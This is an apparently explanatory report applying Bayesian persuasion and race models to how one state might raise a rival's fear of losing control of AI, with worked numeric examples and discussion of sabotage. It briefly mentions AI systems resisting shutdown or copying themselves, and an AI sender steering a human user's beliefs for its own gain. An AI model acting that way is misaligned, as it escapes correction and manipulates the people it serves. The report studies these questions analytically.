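# Bayesian persuasion as a strategy for raising a rival's estimate of AI risk

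## What is Bayesian persuasion, and who is persuading whom here?

Bayesian persuasion is a theory in economics about changing what someone does by choosing what evidence they will see. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced it with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order) and must by law report the results. The judge knows what the prosecutor wants and draws correct conclusions from the evidence. Even so, a well-chosen investigation gets the prosecutor more convictions than one that uncovers the truth.

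States racing to build advanced AI face a similar problem. Suppose one of two such states fears the race will end with AI systems that nobody controls, while the other is less worried and keeps racing. The worried state might share safety research, test results or accident reports, hoping the other state will become worried too and slow down. It is then in roughly the prosecutor's position, except that no law obliges a state to report what it finds. The other state also has good reason to wonder whether the warning is a trick to make it fall behind.

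Kamenica's (2019) review of the field describes three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, change how easily they can do it, or give them information. American limits on selling advanced chips to China, for instance, affect what China can build. Persuasion in this sense changes only the other side's estimate of the danger, leaving its chips, money and options as they were.

The obvious real-world pair is the United States and China. Donald Trump has summed up the rivalry as "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, the Chinese account included the line that "AI must be kept under human control", and the American account announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human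 control of military SI* reports that Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". It also covers a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the risk of humanity losing control. It is hard to tell from public remarks like these which government is privately more worried. Either government could be the persuader, and so could a laboratory in either country.

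### Why a catastrophe would hit both states

Loss of control has a fairly settled definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". These scenarios could involve one system or many, and could result from an accident or a deliberate act, including a human decision to release a system that pursues goals on its own. Researchers try to make the risk concrete by looking for abilities a system would need first, such as copying itself to other machines or resisting shutdown.

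People who model the race usually assume that such a disaster would also harm states that did not cause it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "public cost", because an uncontrolled superintelligence (a system far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking) would threaten both the developer and its rival. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses payoffs in which both countries are harmed if either develops the technology by the fast and risky route. The worried state therefore has a stake in its rival's beliefs, because its own caution only partly protects it if the rival carries on.

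The assumption is strong, though. Abraham and colleagues concede that one country might be better than another at pushing the risk onto others. A smaller failure, such as a runaway system that damages one country's networks before engineers contain it, might hurt mainly the country that built it. The case for persuasion is clearest for the largest disasters, which no country could plausibly escape.

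### The running example

The worried state is the sender. It, or a laboratory or institute inside it, tries to change the rival state's belief about AI risk. The rival, which economists would call the receiver, sees the evidence, revises its belief and then decides whether to race or slow down. A state's belief here means the belief of whichever officials make that decision, and they may well disagree among themselves.

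The rival does not know whether racing is dangerous. Its prior, p, is the probability it gives to "racing is dangerous" before it sees any evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterward. The rival slows down only if its posterior reaches its action threshold, t. In the running example, p is 0.2 and t is 0.5, so without evidence the rival races.

Where would a threshold come from? The rival can make two mistakes. It can slow down when there was no danger, which costs it lost ground, L. Or it can race into a real danger, which costs it D. Slowing down is the better bet when the probability of danger times D is at least as large as the probability of safety times L, and a little algebra turns that into

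t = L / (L + D)

A threshold of 0.5 means that the rival thinks the two mistakes equally bad. That is a rather complacent rival. If it thought a catastrophe nine times as bad as lost ground, its threshold would be 0.1, and with a prior of 0.2 it would have slowed down already. So a state can race because it thinks the danger unlikely, or because it dreads falling behind, and evidence about AI systems speaks mainly to the unlikelihood. (Both costs also depend on what the sender does in the meantime, which the example leaves aside.)

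A signal is any test or report whose result depends on whether the danger is real. Suppose the sender has an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it resists shutdown. The test raises an alarm 80% of the time if racing is dangerous, and falsely raises one 10% of the time if racing is safe. The rival knows both rates.

The rival's prior implies that, of 100 cases that look the same to it before the test, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe.

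| | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| No alarm | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An alarm puts the rival somewhere in the top row, where 16 cases out of 24 are dangerous. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum with probabilities:

posterior = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

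The alarm has moved the rival from 0.20 to 0.67. That is past its threshold, and it slows down.

The same test can also reassure a rival that the sender hoped to frighten. If it raises no alarm, the rival is in the bottom row, where only 4 cases in 76 are dangerous, and its estimate falls to about 0.05. The estimate rises to 0.67 in 24% of cases and falls to about 0.05 in the other 76%, so on average it stays at the 0.20 it started from. Kamenica and Gentzkow build their whole analysis on this equality between the average estimate and the starting one, since it is the only limit that rational updating puts on the sender.

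Too many false alarms can make the test unpersuasive. If the test still detects 80% of real dangers but raises a false alarm in 30% of safe cases instead of 10%, an alarm raises the rival's estimate only to 0.40, and it goes on racing. For a rival with these numbers, an alarm has to be at least four times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't to stop it racing.

All of these figures are invented. Nobody has measured how often an evaluation correctly predicts loss of control, because no loss of control on this scale has happened. One system's behaviour in a test is also not the same as the danger of the race as a whole. Two states could agree on every detail of a test result and still disagree about what the 80% and the 10% should be.

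### Four ways to send a warning

The arithmetic above assumed that the rival could trust the alarm, but how much the rival can trust a warning depends on what kind it is. Cheap talk is a statement that the sender gives up nothing to make and that the rival cannot check, such as a minister's speech about the dangers of superintelligence. Verifiable evidence is something the sender can withhold but cannot forge, such as a failure that the rival's own engineers can reproduce. A costly signal is an action that involves a sacrifice an insincere sender would refuse to make. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a state that mobilises troops in a crisis, and a state that halted its own largest AI projects would be sending a similar signal. In a committed test, the sender fixes how it will produce and report the evidence before it knows the result, and cannot change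 this afterwards.

Only the committed test is Bayesian persuasion in Kamenica and Gentzkow's strict sense. In their example, the commitment comes from the prosecutor's legal duty to report.

Whether a test result persuades the rival can depend on whether the sender committed in advance to how it would run and report the test. Suppose the sender runs the 80/10 test up to five times, stops at the first alarm and publishes only that run. The report is true and the rival can check it, but the sender cannot prove that there were no earlier runs without an alarm. If the runs are independent, a safe world now produces a publishable alarm about 41% of the time, and a dangerous world almost always does. A rival that suspects this practice puts the probability of danger at 0.38 and keeps racing, whereas the same report would have moved it to 0.67 if it had trusted that the test was run only once.

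Medicine has a remedy for this. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the major biomedical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers publicly registered it before enrolling any patients. No such registry binds two governments that are racing each other, so a sender will usually have to rely on something weaker than a committed test.

The strict model is still useful for two reasons. First, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender can keep the right to conceal results without changing the outcome, provided that the rival knows which test the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender discloses. The problem in the five-run case was that the rival did not know which test the sender had chosen. Second, they prove that a sender with full commitment does at least as well as it would under any other form of communication, so the strict model gives an upper limit on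 what the sender can achieve by communicating. If a committed test could not bring the rival to slow down, then in their set-up a speech could not either.

Their set-up also assumes that both sides start from the same prior. That assumption fails here, because the sender is by definition more worried than the rival. The rival's update from 0.20 to 0.67 still holds, since it uses only the rival's own prior and the two alarm rates. But the sender's calculations change, because it expects alarms more often than the rival does.

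### What researchers have and have not modelled

Economists have studied this kind of persuasion for fifteen years and have applied the theory to lobbying, courts, advertising and much else. AI researchers have used it too, with different senders and receivers. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) proposes that humans act as senders and AI systems as receivers, so that well-chosen information steers the systems towards human goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) builds on a version with several competing senders. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, make the AI system the sender and a human user the receiver. The user wants to guess a string of yes-or-no facts correctly, and the system wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. They prove that when the system chooses the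 communication strategy that is best for itself, the user scores at most one and a half times what they would have scored by guessing from the prior. The bound applies to one particular game, but it shows that the receiver may gain little from a self-interested sender's information.

None of this work concerns states, or beliefs about danger. The models that do concern states mostly assume that the danger is common knowledge. Abraham and colleagues analyse a game in which two countries choose between a careful and an accelerated path, and they assume that all countries have the same information and the same perceptions of the risks. They conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the danger, and ways for the United States and China to share information and establish that assessment. This advice is sensible, but their model cannot examine it because it assumes a shared assessment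 from the start. They leave "differing perceptions" and "incomplete information" to future work.

Roussel and colleagues come closer to the question, but their model treats the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence as objective and the same for everyone. They then observe that states act on perceptions, and argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence may show that alarm has spread, but it gives very little indication of whether one government is more alarmed than the other, which a would-be persuader needs to know. Roussel and colleagues list each player's "potentially asymmetric belief" about the cost among the extensions they have not attempted.

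Among other race models, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, which could create conditions for cooperation. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically, so it cancels out when each decides whether to wait or deploy. If that were right, a warning about the size of the disaster would not change the decision. Whether it is right depends on what a state gains from racing and on whether its own restraint makes the disaster less likely.

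As of late 2026 there seems to be no published model in which one state tries to persuade another that AI is dangerous, though the literature is young and moving fast, and someone may well have a draft. The closest work is probably Patell and Guest's paper, which borrows from the study of how states make credible promises to one another. It covers the same parties and includes something like an action threshold. They argue that the United States need not reassure its adversaries completely, only enough to keep them below the point at which they would start a preventive war. But their United States is trying to convey its own intentions, that it would not use powerful AI to crush other countries, and it succeeds if its rival becomes less afraid, whereas a state that warns of loss of control wants its rival to be more afraid, and of something that neither of them controls.

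## What does a state gain if its rival fears losing control of AI?

A sender hopes that a more worried rival will slow down, but the rival might respond in other ways. It might keep racing and spend more on making its systems safe, or it might propose an agreement. It might race harder because it expects someone to build dangerous AI and doesn't want that to be a careless sender. It might also attack the sender's AI projects by hacking them or even launching missiles.

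A sender that sincerely fears loss of control gains if the rival slows down or spends more on safety. It also gains from an agreement, though that would bind the sender too. A rival that races harder makes the problem worse. Sabotage by the rival usually hurts the sender, unless the sender values a general slowdown enough to accept damage to its own laboratories.

### What the sender gets when the rival pauses

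Roussel and colleagues supply a model in which to measure the gain. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state has no such chance. (A "pause" here is a little odd. Work goes on with maximum precautions, and one of the two still gets there first.) Each state's expected payoff is

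payoff = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own system stays under control if it wins, which is 0.85 for a racer and 1 for a pauser, and s′ is the same chance for the other state. A safe win is worth 1. C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale, so C = 10 means a disaster ten times as bad as a safe win is good. C appears in both brackets because the disaster also harms the loser of the race. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.

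A state's chance of winning depends on its lead, Δ, and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When both states act alike, the one ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ). With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, that factor is about 4.5, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 82%.

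Take two states that are level, with W = 1, and a sender for whom C is 10. The payoff function gives:

| Sender | Rival | Chance of loss of control | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 15% | −1.08 |
| Pauses | Races | 12.3% | −1.04 |
| Races | Pauses | 12.3% | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 0% | 0.50 |

If the sender pauses alone, the risk falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will usually win the race and the danger then comes from its system. If the rival pauses too, the risk disappears. The rival's pause is therefore worth about 1.5 to a sender that has already paused, which is more than a safe victory in the race.

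The sender would also gain a good deal if its rival spent more on safety. Roussel and colleagues leave this middle option to future work, but their function can be applied to it. Suppose the sender pauses and the rival continues, with enough extra precautions to cut its accident risk from 15% to 5%. The precautions also slow the rival, so it wins less often, and the overall risk falls from 12.3% to about 3%.

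A sender that doesn't fear AI at all (C = 0) also gains, because its payoff from racing rises from 0.43 to 0.69 when the rival pauses. This gain is why a rival might suspect a trick.

### How frightened the rival has to be

What the rival gives up by pausing depends on what the sender is doing, which the simple threshold t = L / (L + D) left aside. Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for the state that is behind (the "laggard"). If the sender pauses, the rival pauses when

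C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and if the sender races, it pauses when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

where B is (1 − s)/σ, or 1.5 here, and P is the sender's chance of winning when both act alike.

At parity, P is 0.5. If the sender pauses, the rival also pauses when C is at least 1.59, but if the sender races, C has to reach 8.86. Pausing reduces both the rival's expected prize and the risk of disaster, and the threshold is the first reduction divided by the second. Against a pausing sender, the rival gives up about 0.19 of a prize and removes 12.3 percentage points of risk. Against a racing sender, it gives up slightly more, 0.24, and removes less than 3 points, so only a very frightened state would pause.

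Roussel and colleagues leave beliefs out of their model, so this report adds them. Suppose that C, the loss from losing control, is 20 if the danger is real and 0 if it is not. The payoffs are linear in C, so a rival that gives the danger a probability p behaves as if C were 20p. Dividing the thresholds for C by 20 therefore gives the action thresholds, the values of p at which the rival changes its action.

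| Case | C needed if sender pauses | C needed if sender races | Belief needed if sender pauses | Belief needed if sender races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.59 | 8.86 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Sender ahead (Δ = 0.1) | 2.79 | 13.42 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Rival ahead (Δ = 0.1) | 0.39 | 4.31 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Level, smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Level, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

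The running example's threshold of 0.5 applies to a rival that is level with the sender and expects it to keep racing. If the sender is ahead and racing, the alarm in that example raises the rival's posterior to 0.667, just below the unrounded threshold of 0.671.

But a rival at 0.20 is already well above 0.08 and 0.14, so it would pause without any evidence if it were sure that the sender would pause too. A sender that puts the danger at 0.5 has a C of 10, which is above 8.86, so at parity it does better to pause whatever the rival does. In this model, a worried sender can therefore get a mildly worried rival to pause by pausing first, if the rival can see that it has stopped. The evidence is useful when the rival's estimate is below 0.08, or when the rival doesn't trust the pause, which is harder to prove than to announce.

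Roussel and colleagues name the four situations that these lines separate. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause regardless of what the other does. In "Trust", each would pause if it expected the other to, and in "Preemption", both race. A sender should worry most about "Subversion", in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. When the two states have equal costs, Subversion appears only if the lead is fairly large, but it can appear at any lead if their beliefs differ. For example, a sender with a belief of 0.5 and the small lead in the table would pause, and a rival with a belief of 0.10 would race past it.

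The figures are sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the belief needed against a racing sender from 0.44 to 0.11, and nobody knows the true value of σ. The conversion to belief also assumes a 15% accident rate even when the danger is not real, with a failed system then giving the winner no benefit. If racing is instead perfectly safe when the danger is not real, the thresholds at parity become about 0.12 against a pausing sender and 0.51 against a racing one. In each case, the belief needed against a racing sender remains well above the one needed against a pausing sender.

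### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan analyses a race already under way and asks when a state would rather deploy its system first than let the other do so. His payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the technology, S the share of it that the follower gets, and π the probability that the system stays aligned with its makers' intentions. I is the cost of building it and D the loss from a catastrophe. The term (1 − π)D is in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. With S = 0, the state deploys whenever πV is greater than I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

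Suppose π is 0.5, V is 4, I is 1 and D is 10. Deploying is worth 2 − 5 − 1 = −4, and following is worth −5. The state deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built the AI. If D were 1,000, both payoffs would be far worse, but deploying would still be better by exactly 1. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss, and it grows with D. In this example it runs from V = 2 to V = 12, and if D doubles to 20, it runs from 2 to 22. Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster of the kind many people expect to make governments more cautious, will fail to slow the race.

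The size of the catastrophe drops out of the rule, but how likely the rival thinks it is still matters a little, because π remains. An uncontrolled system is worth nothing to the state that built it, so a rival that lowers its π expects a smaller prize. With I = 1 and V = 4, it stops deploying once π falls below 0.25. But if V is 100, π has to fall below 0.01, and people who believe in a decisive race tend to think V is very large.

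The two models disagree sharply because they differ on how much risk a state removes by holding back. Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys anyway and no more safely, so his follower faces the same probability of catastrophe as his leader. Restraint therefore removes no risk, which makes the denominator in the division above zero and the threshold infinite. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the rival's restraint removes a lot of risk if the sender also holds back and a little if it doesn't.

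Tan contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, who find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived harm from the technology exceeds the advantage of being first. He notes that countries in their model choose before the race begins, whereas in his the opponent accelerates by default. He also accepts that if reliable monitoring shows that the opponent cannot deploy for a long time, a state can weigh the catastrophe against the benefit of winning in the ordinary way.

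Whether frightening a rival helps the sender depends on what the rival expects the sender to do. A rival that is certain the sender will keep racing is close to the case Tan describes, and frightening it won't help much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes that rival's choice as "risk omnicide or lose" and supposes that some would risk omnicide. A sender that has visibly stopped takes the rival out of that case. As support, Tan notes that the American and Chinese race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger, but this is weak evidence because the governments may not have believed the experts.

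Sharing the value of the technology could also help. If the follower received half, neither state in Tan's model would have a reason to deploy first. In the example with D = 10, a share of about 45% is enough to hold deployment back to the point that is best for the two states together. A warning combined with an offer to share the benefits might succeed where the warning alone fails.

### Racing, pacing and the middle ground

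In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses once, so neither can respond to the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two competitors continuously adjust their speed, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), while each watches the other. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. There is no danger while the more capable competitor is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both competitors' profits. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

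The main result concerns the effective hazard. A hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, and the effective hazard is the constant rate that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value it has in the model. A competitor's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither competitor gains by departing from it, and permanent pacing along the safety threshold is not.
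- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing survives.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, disaster is rare enough that both competitors do better by racing than by pacing. Above 1, a leader gains by pausing for a while even if its opponent never pauses, because only the more capable system creates danger in this model. The leader can therefore remove the risk on its own for a time, which Tan's states cannot do.

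In the middle range, a frightened rival might either race or slow down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and one competitor slightly ahead. If the leader slows down until the other catches up and then races, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races if its opponent will never slow down. If the opponent would slow down in response, slowing down is the better choice. A sender that has raised its rival's fear into this range has made a slower race possible, but it still has to convince the rival that both will slow down together.

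Under their pacing strategy, the competitor that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits for it. A leading sender that frightens its rival should therefore not expect the rival to slow first. The table above supports this, since a rival that is behind needs more fear to slow down than one that is level.

In their model, faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so sharing safety research may reduce how much fear the sender needs to create. But when competitors can see only each other's deployed systems, a longer lag between building and deploying makes cheating more tempting, and in the middle range pacing survives only if the lag is short.

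However, their competitors know the hazard. A rival that was unsure of it would lower its estimate after each year without an incident, and its fear would fade unless something renewed it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a different choice, how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value. As in Tan's account, a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so, in Dziuda's words, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". But according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave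 everyone better off. Presumably this is because a firm needs less speed to keep up with a slower opponent. They claim only that commitment devices help in some environments, and a market of firms may not be a good guide to two governments. Still, the finding is consistent with the drop from 8.86 to 1.59 in Roussel and colleagues' thresholds, in that a sender's own restraint can achieve much of what it might otherwise need evidence to achieve.

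### When fear turns against the sender

Evidence that makes the rival more afraid can also make it race harder. Tan models this as the "saviour's trap". Suppose the rival thinks that its own system would stay under control with probability 0.6 and the sender's with probability 0.4. Deploying first protects the rival from the sender's carelessness, so Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the value of leading, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities. With S = 0 and I = 1, a rival that ignores the premium deploys once V reaches 1.67. If it counts the premium, it deploys once V reaches 0.67 when D is 3, and at any value of V when D is 5.

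Tan finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, who have justified racing by the need to get ahead of less careful competitors. The danger for a sender depends on what its evidence is about. A test showing that advanced systems in general resist control lowers the rival's confidence in everyone, including itself, while a report of an accident in the sender's own laboratory may mainly lower the rival's confidence in the sender. A sender facing a rival that reasons this way might want to frighten it only up to a point, which would affect the sender's choice of test.

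Raising a rival's fear of AI can also backfire by provoking sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The rivals fear that the project might succeed and leave them at its owner's mercy, or that its owner might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. A warning about loss of control strengthens the second fear.

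Roussel and colleagues' model has no option to sabotage, but its numbers suggest that the motive for sabotage would be strongest when the rival has paused and the sender is still racing. The rival then faces a 12.3% risk of disaster, all of it from the sender's project. If the rival's C is 10, its expected loss is 1.2, which is more than a safe win would be worth to it. A sender that persuades its rival to stop and then keeps racing would therefore leave it with a grievance and a reason to sabotage the sender's project.

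Fear isn't necessary for sabotage, though. In the simplest version of Root's model of the American and Chinese race, the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would give the highest economic growth. A warning may therefore increase the risk of sabotage less than it first appears to, at least between states that already have reasons to attack each other's projects.

A sender that wants everyone to slow down, itself included, might even find the threat of sabotage useful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which the fear of attack keeps development slow with few actual attacks. A main concern in the paper is that this arrangement is stable only if states can see into each other's projects and reach them. Security would have to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals while still letting a rival state watch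 and, if necessary, interfere. Projects are probably easy to see while the most advanced training runs need many thousands of specialised chips. If a small, well-hidden facility could do the same work, a frightened rival could no longer tell whether the sender had stopped.

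## How far can a well-designed test move the rival?

The 80/10 test in the running example gets the rival to slow down 24% of the time. With the same prior and threshold, the best test the sender could choose raises this to 40%, even though the rival knows how the test works and why the sender picked it. The reasoning comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, where it is easiest to follow.

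### The prosecutor's best investigation

The judge and the prosecutor both start out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge always acquits if he investigates nothing, and she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty if he uncovers the whole truth.

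The prosecutor can win more convictions than full disclosure would give him, because full disclosure leaves the judge more certain than she needs to be to convict. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. A full investigation sorts the defendants into a "convict" group of 30 and an "acquit" group of 70. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, describes what happens when the prosecutor lets some innocent people into the "convict" group. After he adds ten, three quarters of the group is guilty, and the judge still convicts them all. He can keep adding innocent people until the group has 30 guilty and 30 innocent, but one more would lead her to acquit everyone.

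The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

The prosecutor can't win more convictions by having the investigation point to guilt every time. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, note that a rational judge who knew of such a policy would ignore the accusation, fall back on her prior and acquit. The accusations persuade her only because the investigation also clears 40 people.

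### The same design for an AI warning

Suppose the sender shares the rival's prior of 0.2 and commits to a test. Out of 100 cases, 20 are dangerous, and the test should raise an alarm in all of them because each true alarm lets the sender add one false alarm. The sender can then add false alarms until they make up half of all alarms, which happens when the test flags 20 of the 80 safe cases, or 25%.

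In symbols, if f is the false-alarm rate and the test catches every real danger, the posterior after an alarm is p / (p + (1 − p)f). Setting that equal to the threshold t gives

f = p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.25

and the chance of an alarm is p / t = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of an alarm | Rival's posterior after an alarm | Chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
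| 0% (full disclosure) | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.71 | 28% |
| 20% | 36% | 0.56 | 36% |
| 25% | 40% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 30% | 44% | 0.45 | 0% |
| 100% (no real evidence) | 100% | 0.20 | 0% |

The chance of a slowdown rises steadily with the false-alarm rate, then drops to zero once an alarm leaves the rival's posterior below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the rival is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. A sender that didn't want to rely on this assumption could set the false-alarm rate at 24%, which leaves the rival at 0.51 after an alarm and still gets a slowdown 39% of the time.

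The ratio p / t also gives the highest probability of stopping other rivals. In Roussel and colleagues' race model, a rival that is level with a racing sender has a threshold of about 0.44, so the best test stops it 45% of the time. If the sender is slightly ahead, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the probability falls to 30%. The prior matters just as much. A rival with a prior of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.5 will slow down at most 4% of the time, whatever the sender shows it.

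Nobody has a test that catches every real danger. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by redefining the unknown as the result of the best test the sender could run. The theory still applies, but the highest chance of a slowdown that the sender can achieve is lower. Suppose the 80/10 test is the best available. An alarm raises the rival's estimate to 0.67, which is more than the sender needs. The sender could announce in advance that it will also declare an alarm in about 12% of the runs that came up quiet. An alarm would then raise the rival's estimate to exactly 0.5, and the chance of a slowdown would go from 24% to 33%. A laboratory probably wouldn't pick quiet runs at random and call them alarms. But if the test gives a score, lowering the score that counts as an alarm would have a similar effect and look like ordinary caution.

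### Why the average cannot move

The best test leaves the rival at 0.5 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%. As with the 80/10 test, the average is still the prior:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2

If a sender shares its rival's prior, no test can raise the rival's average estimate of the danger. The sender can only choose how that estimate varies across the possible results. Full disclosure raises it to 1 in the 20% of cases where the danger is real and lowers it to 0 in the rest. If the sender discloses nothing, the estimate stays at 0.2 and the rival never slows down. The best test has alarming results that raise the estimate just enough to make the rival slow down.

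This also proves that 40% is the limit. Each slowdown needs a posterior of at least 0.5. If slowdowns happened more than 40% of the time, the average posterior would be above 0.2 even if the rival's estimate were zero in every other case.

Sending a series of reports does not help either. Kamenica points out that a sender can include any follow-up investigation in its choice of the original one, so ten years of evaluations and incident reports amount to one large test with many possible results. A sender that expects its campaign to make a rational rival more worried on average must think the rival's starting estimate is too low, but it has no reason to think so if the two share a prior.

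A test can still benefit the sender because the rival switches from racing to slowing down once its estimate of AI risk crosses a threshold, rather than slowing gradually as the estimate rises. A reassuring result leaves the sender no worse off, since the rival would have raced anyway, while a sufficiently alarming one leads the rival to slow down.

### Reading the answer off a graph

The method for finding the best test came out of arms control. According to Kamenica's review, the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists, including Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns, from 1966 to 1968. They worried, among other things, that American negotiating strategy might unintentionally reveal something about the American arsenal to the Russians. Aumann and Maschler worked out how much an informed player should reveal in a long-running game, and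 Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem has the same mathematical form.

The sender gets 1 if the rival slows down and 0 if it races. The rival slows down once its estimate of the danger, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. A graph of the sender's payoff against that estimate is therefore a single step, at 0 below 0.5 and at 1 from 0.5 up.

A test with two possible results gives two points on this graph, one for each posterior. The sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between them. For full disclosure, the line joins the points at estimates 0 and 1, and its height at the prior of 0.2 is 0.2. For the 80/10 test, the line joins the points at 0.05 and 0.67, and its height at the prior is 0.24.

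A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph would rise in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top of the step, at an estimate of 0.5, and then run flat to the right-hand edge. Economists call this line the concave envelope, concave closure or concavification. No test can produce a payoff above the string, but every point on it is achievable with some test. At an estimate of 0.2, the string's height is 0.4. The ends of the sloping part, at 0 and 0.5, are the two posteriors that the best test produces.

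The shape of the sender's payoff curve therefore determines which test is best for the sender. A well-chosen test helps if the string lies above the curve at the prior. If the curve is a dome, the string lies along it and the sender can't do better than revealing nothing. If the curve is a bowl, the string touches it only at the two ends, so full disclosure is best. If it is a straight line, every test gives the sender the same expected payoff.

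### What the rival gets from a slanted test

The best test is slanted, in that it errs only towards alarm, but it involves no false report. The sender announces that a quarter of safe cases will set off an alarm, and the rival reads each alarm accordingly, as an even chance of danger. If it learned of the alarm but not the design, and assumed it came from the 80/10 test, it would put the danger at 0.67 when it should say 0.5. That would be deception, and it is why the rival's knowledge of the design is part of the model. (The rival must also believe that the sender kept to the design.)

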